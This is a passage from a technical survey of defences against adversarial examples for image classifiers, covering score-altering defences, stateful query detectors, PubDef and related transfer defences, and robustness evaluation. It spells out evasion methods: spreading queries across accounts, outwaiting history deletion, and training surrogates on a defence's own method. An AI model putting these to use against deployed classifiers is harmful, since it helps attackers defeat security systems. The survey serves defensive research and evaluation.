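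With 1,000 queries at ε = 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 99.38% of CIFAR-10 images without a defence and 30.71% with gradient confusion. The rates were 47.31% for Random Logit Scaling, 43.41% for the sine version of AAA and 80.52% for input noise. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the attack succeeded less often against AAA (26.74%) than against gradient confusion (33.83%).

Javeri and colleagues then ran two adaptive attacks on the transformer, one that averages ten queries and one that reverses direction. They report the success rate of the better attack against each defence, which was 40.53% for AAA, 36.19% for Random Logit Scaling and 30.12% for gradient confusion. However, ordinary Square Attack had already achieved 33.83% against gradient confusion. An attacker would use whichever attack works best, so the figure for gradient confusion should be at least that high, and its lead over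 Random Logit Scaling is small at best.

The explanation for the defence's success is also incomplete. Over 100 attack steps on ten CIFAR-10 images, the returned probabilities turned the apparent gradient away from the true one by about 25° to 28° on average. The angle would have to exceed 90° to reverse the attacker's progress. For a random search with very small steps, the paper's theory implies that a 26° angle makes at least 14% of decisions wrong, which should slow an attack but not stop it. The returned scores may also jump between neighbouring images, because the defence solves a separate problem for each query.

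Gradient confusion distorts the scores more than competing defences do. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.28 for AAA. The total can exceed the nominal limit of 0.5 because the defence rescales the probabilities and corrects the label after applying the limit.

### The labels are still there

Dashed Line Defense, Random Logit Scaling and gradient confusion all leave the predicted label unchanged, so a decision-based attack gets the same answers as it would without them. The earlier results for RayS on undefended networks, where it succeeded on nearly every image, therefore also apply to networks with these defences. None of the three papers tests a decision-based attack, but Fu and colleagues state that their defence neither helps nor harms in this case, and Dashtbani and colleagues list such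 attacks as a limitation of theirs.

Dashtbani and colleagues reply that decision-based attacks need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best score-based attacks. This argument is weaker now than it was a few years ago. In the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, RayS and DPAttack each succeeded on more than half of the ImageNet images within 200 queries.

An attacker can always ignore the scores, so a defence that only alters them can never protect a model better than returning the label alone. Such a defence is useful to services whose customers need scores, and there are many of these. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) points out that computer vision services often return confidence scores for the top few classes.

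### Detecting near-duplicate queries

Stateful detection works on the queries instead of the answers. The service keeps a record of past queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar to them. This can catch both score-based and decision-based attacks, since both submit many versions of the same image.

Comparing every new image with every old one pixel by pixel would be too slow, so detectors use hashing. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, rounds the pixel values coarsely so that small changes usually disappear. It then slides a window along the list of values and turns the contents of each window into a short code, or hash. Identical windows always get identical hashes. The service keeps a sample of the hashes from each image and flags a new query if enough of its hashes match those of an earlier one.

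Suppose the rounding uses steps of 50 levels and an attacker changes every pixel value by 2. About 4% of the values cross into a different step. A window of 20 values stays unchanged with probability $0.96^{20}$, or 44%, so nearly half of the hashes still match. Two unrelated photographs would share almost no hashes, except in plain areas such as sky.

A detector that needs only a few matches to trigger an alarm catches more attacks but also flags harmless images that resemble each other, such as successive frames from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses a low threshold and adds a second check based on the history of the model's probabilities ("soft labels").

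The first stage groups similar queries by hashing them, using a secret random offset and random rounding to make it harder for an attacker to predict which images will match. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the second stage takes the class predicted for the first query and lists that class's probability for each query in order. An attack uses each answer to choose its next query, so these probabilities tend to drift. The probabilities for harmless frames should vary without such a pattern.

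The detector looks for the drift with the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test of whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. It computes

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $n$ is the number of queries in the group, $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between probabilities $k$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. A large $Q$ is unlikely if the values are independent. The detector raises an alarm if the chance of a value at least this large is below 2.5%.

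Lee and colleagues mixed queries from five attacks, including Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Square Attack, with ordinary photographs and camera frames. The table gives averages over the attacks. "Tuned" means they adjusted Blacklight's settings for the best overall accuracy.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries caught | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, attack queries caught | ImageNet, false alarms |
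|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Hashing and soft-label history | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The second check helps. In a separate test, the new detector raised no alarms on 100 sequences of successive camera frames, whereas Blacklight, with its default settings, flagged nearly all of them. A scene that changes gradually in one direction, such as a car driving towards the camera, might still produce drifting probabilities.

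Even 6% is a high rate of false alarms if attacks are rare. If one query in 1,000 belonged to an attack, the service would raise about 60 false alarms for every true one. The rate would probably be lower in a service that receives few video frames, which made up a large share of the harmless images in this test.

The new detector also needed about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That is early in a HopSkipJump attack, which took 20,000 to 24,000 queries against an undefended model in the same study, but it may be too late to stop Square Attack, which can fool an undefended ImageNet network in a few dozen queries.

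The detector needed modest memory and computing time, using at most about 25 megabytes on ImageNet and about 5 milliseconds per query without a graphics processor. But a large service would have to store far more query history.

### Adaptive attackers and multiple accounts

Attackers have repeatedly weakened stateful detectors by making their queries look less alike. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues re-tested three recent detectors whose developers had reported that an earlier adaptive attack never succeeded. They found all three considerably weaker than claimed. One also produced many false alarms on traffic signs, because different speed-limit signs look similar. It answers a flagged query with the stored prediction for the most similar earlier image, so a false alarm could give a driver-assistance system the wrong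 speed limit.

Defenders reply that randomness makes evasion take more effort. Ali and colleagues found that randomly cropping and resizing each query lowered their own attack's success rate by up to 26.5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues ran an earlier adaptive attack against their hashing stage, and it failed on all 20 images in each data set, even with 50,000 queries per image. With so few images, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%, and the test didn't include the newer attack.

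An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts. Suppose a service keeps a separate history for each account and blocks an account after 45 suspicious queries. A Square Attack that needs 74 queries would take two accounts, while a HopSkipJump run of 22,000 queries would take about 490. The detector therefore makes attacks that need many queries very inconvenient but barely affects the most efficient ones.

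A shared history for all accounts removes this loophole, but the service then has to store and search everyone's queries. One detector that Ali and colleagues examined would need about 95 gigabytes for a million users with 100 queries each. The service must eventually delete old records, and an attacker can wait for that before continuing. A shared history could also flag harmless users who submit the same popular picture.

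### Whether a higher price is enough

These defences make attacks require more queries, but they do not remove the adversarial examples. Someone who obtains the weights can leave out the noise, the altered scores and the detector, and run PGD on the underlying network. A transferred example needs only one query, so it leaves no series of similar queries to detect, and altered scores cannot affect it. The transfer attack LGV succeeded on about 90% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 in the *RobustBlack* tests, and would do equally well if any of the three score-altering defences from 2026 were added.

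The developers of these defences argue that most real attackers have neither the model's weights nor unlimited queries. Javeri and colleagues say white-box assumptions are often unrealistic for models behind a remote interface. The defences also need no retraining, and many do not reduce accuracy. They can reinforce one another, because an attacker who averages away noise has to submit the same image many times, which stateful detectors are designed to detect. Panebianco and colleagues add that a burst of queries may trigger a firewall, and that frequent queries can become expensive.

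Attacks often cost little to begin with, which is an argument against relying on defences that disturb or detect queries. If a service charged one dollar per 1,000 images, a Square Attack of 74 queries would cost 7 cents, and the average successful NES attack against the stronger input noise would cost 3 dollars. A full SPSA run of 1,638,400 queries would cost over 1,600 dollars, but few attackers would need one. An adversarial example may also work many times after the attacker has paid for it once, and newer attacks keep reducing the number of queries needed.

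Making query attacks harder is worthwhile when each success is worth little to the attacker and good surrogate models are hard to find. It does little to protect a standard image classifier, because anyone can download a similar network and transfer examples from it. To defend against both query and transfer attacks, a developer can combine query defences with training against transferred examples, for instance by adding input noise to a PubDef model.

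## Defences trained against transferred examples

A developer can make transfer attacks less effective by training the network on adversarial examples made on other models. This can take less compute than ordinary adversarial training and reduce accuracy on clean images by less, but it protects against fewer attacks.

### Ensemble adversarial training

In 2017, adversarial training with PGD took too much compute for ImageNet, so developers made each training example with a single gradient step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training on these examples can produce gradient masking. The training attack uses the network's own gradients, so training can lower the loss either by making the network robust or by making the loss curve so sharply around each image that a single step is a weak attack.

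They found the second outcome in an Inception v3 network trained this way. It kept 73.4% accuracy under its own single-step attack, but only 59.2% under the strongest transferred attack. When the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient, accuracy fell to 35.2%.

In each batch, ensemble adversarial training generates adversarial examples from either the network being trained or one of several other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken the examples from the fixed networks by distorting its own gradients, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly.

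The table gives accuracy for an Inception ResNet v2 on ImageNet at ε = 16/256. The last column is the lowest accuracy over 20 attacks from networks not used in training.

| Training | No attack | Own single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Single-step adversarial | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

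The ensemble-trained network won the first round of the 2017 defence competition, but it did not resist iterated white-box attacks. The runner-up in the final round put random resizing and padding in front of the same network, and Uesato and colleagues reduced that system's accuracy to about 1%.

The transfer results are also out of date. The strongest attacks in the test took a single step, because the iterated attacks of the time rarely transferred. Iterated attacks now transfer more often because they use momentum and image transformations. Attack papers such as *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) still use ensemble-trained Inception networks as targets.

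### DVERGE and TRS

Another defence averages the outputs of several networks, so that an attack has to fool more than one. This helps only if the networks have different weaknesses, but networks trained on the same data tend to have the same ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, look for each network's weaknesses and train the others to avoid them. Take a picture of a cat, $x$, and a picture of a dog, $x_s$. PGD alters the dog picture slightly until one layer of network $j$ responds to it almost as it does to the cat:

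$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f_j^l$ is the output of layer $l$. The result still looks like a dog, but network $j$ should label it a cat, so the alteration contains the non-robust features that network $j$ associates with cats. The other networks then train to label this picture a dog. Each network $i$ minimises

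$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\neq i} L\big(f_i(x'_j),\, y_s\big),$$

where $y_s$ is the label of the dog picture. The networks take turns, so the sources keep changing, unlike the fixed sources in ensemble adversarial training. A network may still use non-robust features as long as the others use different ones, which helps to preserve clean accuracy.

In an ensemble of three small CIFAR-10 networks, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one network also fooled another. With ADP, an earlier method for making networks differ, 60% to 70% did.

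*TRS* (2021) works on the gradients directly. For each pair of networks $F$ and $G$, it adds two penalties to the training loss:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla_x L_F, \nabla_x L_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le r}\big(\|\nabla_{\hat x} L_F\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat x} L_G\|_2\big).$$

The first penalty pushes the two gradients towards a right angle. Without the absolute value, it would push them in opposite directions, and the networks' outputs would conflict. The second penalty keeps the gradients small throughout a neighbourhood of the image, which makes the loss smoother.

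The reason for the second penalty is a bound on how often a targeted attack fools both networks. For an L2 budget ε, the probability is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1+S)/2}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the networks' average losses on clean images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either network gives for the attacker's chosen class. $B$ limits the size of the gradients, $S$ is their highest cosine similarity, and β limits how quickly they change. Lowering $S$ from 1 (aligned gradients) to 0 (perpendicular gradients) reduces the factor in brackets only from 2 to 1.71, whereas reducing $B$ shrinks the whole term.

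Under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, an ensemble trained with only the cosine penalty had 0% accuracy, while TRS had 50.5% and DVERGE 37.1%. This ε is less than a third of the usual 8/255. At ε = 0.02, TRS's accuracy fell to 15.1%.

DVERGE and TRS both make the members of an ensemble differ from one another, but an attacker uses models from outside the ensemble. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) re-tested both methods on CIFAR-10 against a wide range of public surrogates, half of them robust. Under the worst attack, DVERGE kept 33.4% accuracy and TRS 30.1%. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to 59.6% and 66.7%, but a leading adversarially trained network kept 68.8%.

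The PubDef paper also applied the TRS penalties between one trainable network and a set of fixed public models, so that the defence would differ from the models an attacker would use. This version reached 49.9%, compared with 88.6% for PubDef, which trains on examples from public models.

### PubDef's threat model and game

PubDef is a defence against attackers who rely on public models. It assumes that they:

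- have the weights of every public model for the task and can run any known transfer attack on them;
- cannot train or fine-tune a model of their own;
- can submit an adversarial example, but cannot query the target repeatedly to improve it.

The attacker chooses one surrogate and one attack algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender's payoff is accuracy.

In a small version, the attacker runs PGD on one of four public models, and the defender has four networks, each trained against examples from one of these models. If the defender always used the same network, the attacker would pick the public model whose examples that network handles worst, so both sides do best by choosing at random with the right probabilities. The defender's accuracy is then 73.0%.

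A single network trained against all four surrogates did much better. Its accuracy against the four attacks was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%, so it stayed above 90% even if the attacker chose the most effective one.

PubDef therefore trains one network by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L\big(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv},i}), y\big)\Big],$$

where $x_{\mathrm{adv},i}$ is the example from the $i$-th pair of surrogate and attack, and $\pi_i$ is its weight. In the simplest version, the developer draws one pair at random for each training step.

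The examples do not depend on the weights θ, so the developer can make them all in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 epochs of this training take as much computation in total as 26 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. Later runs take less because they can reuse the same examples.

### One source model for each type of training

Training against every public model would take a lot of compute, so PubDef trains against one model from each of four groups: naturally trained models, models adversarially trained for L∞ changes, models adversarially trained for L2 changes, and models trained to withstand corruptions such as blur. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, too few public L2 models were available, so PubDef uses only the other three groups.

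The developer starts with the most robust model in each group and an arbitrary naturally trained one. After training PubDef, the developer attacks it from all the public models. If another model in a group gives a stronger attack than the chosen one, the developer replaces the chosen model with it.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on which public models the defence trains against. On CIFAR-10, the default selection gave 88.6% accuracy under the worst attack. Picking a random model from each group gave 77.3% on average, and ignoring the groups gave 62.9%, which is worse than adversarial training. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised robust accuracy by about one percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

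### Results against 264 attacks

The main test combined 24 public models, 12 naturally trained and 12 robust, with 11 attack algorithms. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with no attack, then accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations. The adversarially trained models are the best RobustBench models that share PubDef's architecture.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
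|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef is 18 to 27 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training under the worst attack, and loses far less clean accuracy. These margins are large enough that its advantage holds despite some doubts about the details. The ImageNet figure is the best result from six versions of the loss, whose results ranged from 57.3% to 63.0%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues also replaced one training source after testing against the public models, so the defence was not developed entirely independently of the test models.

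The "worst attack" is the single combination that does best over the whole test set. An attacker who submitted examples from several surrogates for the same image would need only one to succeed, so accuracy would be lower. Yang and colleagues used this stricter rule for DVERGE, counting an image as robust only if all 30 of its adversarial versions failed.

Sitawarin and colleagues also made examples on three ensembles of four public models. These examples were weaker than those made on the best single surrogate, and left 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The team left more sophisticated ensemble attacks to future work.

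### Why four attacks were enough

On CIFAR-10, PubDef was trained on four combinations of source model and attack algorithm, then tested on 260 new ones. Its accuracy was 90.3% under the worst attack seen in training and 88.6% under the worst new one. The corresponding drop was 1.8 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet.

The proposed explanation is that transferred examples occupy only a small part of the region the perturbation budget permits. An adversarially trained network has to resist every change within that budget, while PubDef has to resist only the changes that attacks on public models produce. If those changes resemble one another, the network can learn to resist most of them by training on a few.

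The evidence for this is good for some groups of models and weak for others. Perturbations made on different L∞-trained models had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, and those made on L2-trained models 0.24. For random directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine similarity would average zero, with a typical deviation of about 0.02. The average for naturally trained models was only 0.04, although PubDef also resists adversarial examples made on them.

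Sitawarin and colleagues also found that about 15 dimensions explained 90% of the variation among perturbations from L∞-trained models. This is less striking given that there were only 44 such perturbations per image, which can span at most 44 dimensions out of 3,072.

Leaving out a group during training gives more direct evidence about how far the protection extends.

| Group left out | Accuracy under the worst attack, CIFAR-10 |
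|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Naturally trained | 83.4% |
| L∞ adversarial training | 80.6% |
| L2 adversarial training | 60.1% |
| Corruption training | 56.9% |

In every case, the worst attack came from the missing group. So PubDef generalises well to new algorithms and to new models of a familiar type, but much less reliably to models trained in a new way. A newly published model trained in a fifth way might be a far better surrogate than any of the 24, and the developer would then have to retrain the defence.

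### White-box and query attacks

PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef to 0% accuracy, so the defence depends on keeping the weights secret. Query attacks also work well against it. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under Square Attack, with and without the input noise described in the previous section.

| Defence | Noise, ν | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
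| None | 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial training | 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 0 | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | 0.01 | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Noise raises PubDef's accuracy after 1,000 queries from 8.8% to 79.8%. However, PubDef's lead over adversarial training on clean images falls from 10.8 percentage points without noise to 3.9 when both defences use the stronger noise. Under attack with that noise, PubDef leads by less than one point.

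A thousand queries is also a small budget for testing noise as a defence, since Square Attack succeeded on most images at 10,000 queries in tests by Dashtbani and colleagues. RayS would be a useful further test because noise of this size probably barely affects it.

Sitawarin and colleagues ran HopSkipJump without noise and with 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the average L∞ distance it found was 0.028 for the undefended network, 0.047 for PubDef and 0.154 for adversarial training. On ImageNet, the undefended network had the largest distance, which suggests the attack was too weak there to measure robustness.

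### Attackers who train their own surrogates

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that their threat model describes the attacks that matter most in practice. A company can keep its weights secret and limit or monitor queries, but it cannot stop someone from crafting an image on a downloaded public model and submitting it once. They add that training a surrogate takes data, expertise and money, and may cost more than the attack is worth. This is plausible for malware detection or authentication, where the training data may be private and one failed attempt can expose the attacker.

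Fenaux and colleagues also regard transfer as the most realistic kind of attack, but they disagree about training. They point out that an attacker needs only the training data to build a surrogate, and that this data typically comes from public sources. Anyone can obtain the training data for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

The ban on fine-tuning also excludes some of the best transfer attacks. LGV, which briefly retrains a downloaded model, had the highest success rate against an undefended ResNet-50 in the tests by Djilani and colleagues. A competent attacker could easily do this retraining.

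A more serious threat is a surrogate trained with PubDef. The source models, attack and code are public, and training takes little compute, which helps the attacker as much as the developer. Attacks generally transfer better when the surrogate and target were trained similarly, so a private copy of the defence could be a much stronger surrogate than any ordinary public model. Sitawarin and colleagues exclude this attacker by assumption, but acknowledge that a sufficiently determined and well-funded attacker could probably get around the defence.

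The 88.6% is therefore a good estimate of protection against attackers who use existing models and tools, but not of accuracy under the best possible transfer attack, even on the same data set.

Newer defences also focus on transferred examples. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to guess at random on ordinary images and to classify them correctly once the service adds a fixed pattern. Yu, Xia and colleagues report better robustness to transferred examples when they optimise the pattern and the network together. *MAPE* (2026) is designed to eliminate perturbations from several sources.

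### Tuning one network for both kinds of attack

PubDef needs a separate defence against query attacks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) tried to defend against both transfer and query attacks by changing only ordinary training settings: learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size. They tested a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. The transfer attack, Common Weakness, used ten surrogates trained with default settings, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries.

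Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48%, but lowered it under Square Attack from 26% to 13%. Clean accuracy fell from 95% to 83%.

Zimmer and Karame attribute this to the smoothness of the loss. A low learning rate produces a network whose loss curves more sharply around each image. The network's gradients then match those of a typical surrogate less closely, which hinders transfer, but a query attack can cross the decision boundary with a smaller change to the image.

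This seems to contradict TRS, which makes networks smoother to reduce transfer. Zimmer and Karame reply that the TRS bound assumes both networks are equally smooth, and they derive a version with separate values. But a more sharply curved target still raises their bound unless it also reduces the similarity between the two networks' gradients enough to compensate. The experiments support their conclusion better than the bound does.

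A genetic algorithm tried 100 combinations of settings to find a compromise between clean accuracy and accuracy under whichever of the two attacks did more damage. The trade-off curve consists of the combinations that no other combination beats on both measures. The best results came from ensembles, including some whose members each trained on a separate share of the data.

The next table shows the settings they recommend for each arrangement. The figures for adversarial training follow from the differences they report.

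| Model | No attack | Transfer attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Single network, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven networks, all data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five networks, random shares of the data, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Three networks, uneven shares of the data, tuned | 90% | 51% | 47% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

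The other baseline was JPEG compression. Tuning beat it by up to 16 points under the transfer attack, although JPEG was 1 to 5 points better for the two ensembles with divided data.

Adversarially trained models were more robust to both attacks than every tuned model, by 21 points on average, and lost only 1 to 4 points of clean accuracy. The advantage of tuning is that training takes little compute. The recommended settings needed 41 epochs on average, while adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model. However, finding those settings requires training 100 configurations.

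The transfer results may also depend on the surrogates' default settings. An attacker who knew about the defence could train surrogates with a low learning rate too, and those surrogates' gradients might match the target's better.

The trade-off is worse on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but lowered accuracy under Square Attack from 34% to 12% and clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

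## How to evaluate a defence reliably

A reliable evaluation needs several kinds of attack, because a defence can resist one kind and fail against another. PubDef, for example, resists most transferred examples but has 0% accuracy under PGD. The procedure below assumes that the tester has the model's weights, as the developer of a defence does. It mostly follows the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues and adds newer tools.

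### State the threat model

The threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For an image classifier, it should give the perturbation budget, whether any wrong label counts as a success, and whether the attacker has access to the model's weights, its output scores or only its predicted labels. Without these details nobody can refute a claim of robustness, because the developer can always reply that an attack broke some unstated rule. Anyone who re-tests the defence must also keep to the threat model. If a developer claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger L2 change does not refute the claim.

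Carlini and colleagues accept that a developer may keep some information secret, provided that it is easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker cannot work it out from queries. New random noise generated for each query meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

An evaluation should always assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* shows how much this matters for simple defences of AI agents that view web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

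### Run AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which combines three white-box attacks with Square Attack, is a good starting point. It has no settings to tune, so a tester is unlikely to weaken it by accident, and its results can be compared across defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

AutoAttack is most reliable on networks that have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same image and don't solve an optimisation problem for each image. For other defences, the AutoAttack figure is provisional.

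AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that they added the warning after testing k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the reduction. That large additional reduction was a sign that 18.50% was still too high, and restarting Square Attack 30 times brought accuracy down to 7.40%.

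### Attack the whole system

An adaptive attack is designed for the defence under test. The tester looks for the parts of the defence that might make a standard attack fail, then changes the attack to deal with them. If a step has no useful gradient, BPDA can substitute an approximate one. If the defence is random, the attack can average gradients over many draws. If a detector rejects suspicious images, the attack's loss must include the detector's output. The attack must also run on the complete system. Attacking only the classifier behind the 2017 denoiser overestimated robust accuracy by 75 points.

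Adaptive attacks matter even for deterministic networks, which AutoAttack evaluates fairly well. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest accuracy under any known attack. Each row of the next table describes an adversarially trained network to which developers added a new component.

| Component and data | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adaptive attack |
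|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, so the gradient there is zero. The adaptive attack used BPDA to get around this. The stable neural ODE adds a block that solves a differential equation. The successful attack ran APGD on the original network without that block, then transferred the examples to the defended network.

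Under AutoAttack, the components appeared to add between 1 and 5 points of robust accuracy. Under the adaptive attacks, all four networks scored slightly lower than the originals. A stronger attack might lower the originals' scores too, so the components may not do harm, but there is no longer any evidence that they help.

An adaptive attack can also fail because it contains a mistake. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding the random draws constant, or removing the defence altogether, and checking that the attack then succeeds. They also recommend trying a new attack on a defence that others have already broken. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) benchmarks existing attack implementations and warns that trusting published code is not enough.

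### What re-testing has found

Developers usually test their own defences, and many have stopped testing too early. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were supposed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Developers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke thirteen published defences that had been tested this way. Some of its methods worked on several defences, but no single method would have broken all thirteen.

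Re-testing takes a lot of work, which may be one reason false claims survive. For the nine ICLR defences, the re-testers spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as attacking them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that there was only one re-testing paper for every ten that proposed a defence.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of new defences and successful attacks. Adversarial training has held up, but it reduces clean accuracy and becomes harder to use as models grow. It also gives little protection against kinds of perturbation the developer did not train for.

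### Run query attacks until accuracy stops falling

The tester should run at least one score-based and one decision-based attack, because the two types fail for different reasons. Altered scores can stop Square Attack, which is score-based, but have no effect on RayS, which is decision-based. However, RayS can get stuck in a poor search direction that Square Attack would avoid.

A simple way to set the query limit is to double it until accuracy stops falling. A plateau shows that more queries won't help this attack, but another attack may still succeed, as AutoAttack did on defences where RayS had levelled off.

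Query attacks may need adapting as well, as Fu and colleagues did when they made Square Attack reverse direction against AAA.

Published comparisons can be misleading about which query attack is strongest. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the service, what the service returns, and how much suitable data the attacker has. They found that some papers gave their own attack more access than the older attacks they compared it with. In one case, they let the older attack use surrogate models too, and the newer paper's claim that its attack was better no longer held.

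They also adapted an attack to services that return scores only for the top few classes. It did better than earlier attacks that use these partial scores, but worse than attacks that use only the label. Since an attacker can always ignore the scores, this shows that attacks using partial scores are underdeveloped. A tester should not assume that an attack using more information is stronger.

Papers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, although a step can take much longer in some attacks than in others. Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack the same running time, so the faster ones ran for more steps, and some of these reached considerably higher success rates.

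### Transfer from three kinds of surrogate

A tester should generate transfer examples on naturally trained surrogates, adversarially trained surrogates and surrogates trained with the defence's own method. An attacker can download the first two kinds, and each works best against a different kind of target. An attacker who has read the defence's paper could train the third kind, but PubDef's tests did not include this attacker.

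If the defence adds a component to an existing network, the tester should also attack that network alone. The stable neural ODE lost 7 points to such an attack. Carlini and colleagues advise continuing a transfer attack until the surrogate is very confident in the wrong label, because an example that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the target's.

### Count an image as broken if any attack breaks it

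An attacker needs only one successful attempt, so the tester should combine the results image by image. Let $c(a(x_i))$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. For a set of attacks $A$ and $N$ images, measured robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a \in A}\ c(a(x_i)).$$

The lowest accuracy under any single attack is higher than the share of images classified correctly under every attack, unless one attack breaks every image that the others break.

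Suppose a model classifies all of 1,000 test images correctly without an attack. PGD makes it misclassify 400 of them and RayS makes it misclassify 380, and 300 images are in both groups.

| | RayS succeeds | RayS fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD succeeds | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| PGD fails | 80 | 520 | 600 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 60% under PGD and 62% under RayS, but measured robust accuracy is 52%, because PGD, RayS or both broke 480 of the 1,000 images. A tester who compared only the averages would report 60%, and would see no sign of gradient masking because PGD, the white-box attack, did slightly better.

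The 80 images that only RayS broke show that the PGD test failed. PGD had access to the weights but did not find adversarial examples that existed within the budget. For comparison, SPSA's 0.2% on the adversarially trained network that Uesato and colleagues tested would be two images here.

The table also roughly indicates how many adversarial examples both attacks missed. RayS broke 300 of the 400 images that PGD broke, or 75%. If RayS also broke 75% of the breakable images that PGD missed, then PGD missed about 107, and about 27 of them escaped both attacks. Robust accuracy would then be about 49%. The real figure is probably lower, because images that are hard for PGD tend to be hard for RayS too.

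After measuring 52%, the tester should look for a common cause among the 80 images, then try PGD with another loss, more restarts or a different step size. If the improved attack breaks all 80, it will probably break some of the other 520.

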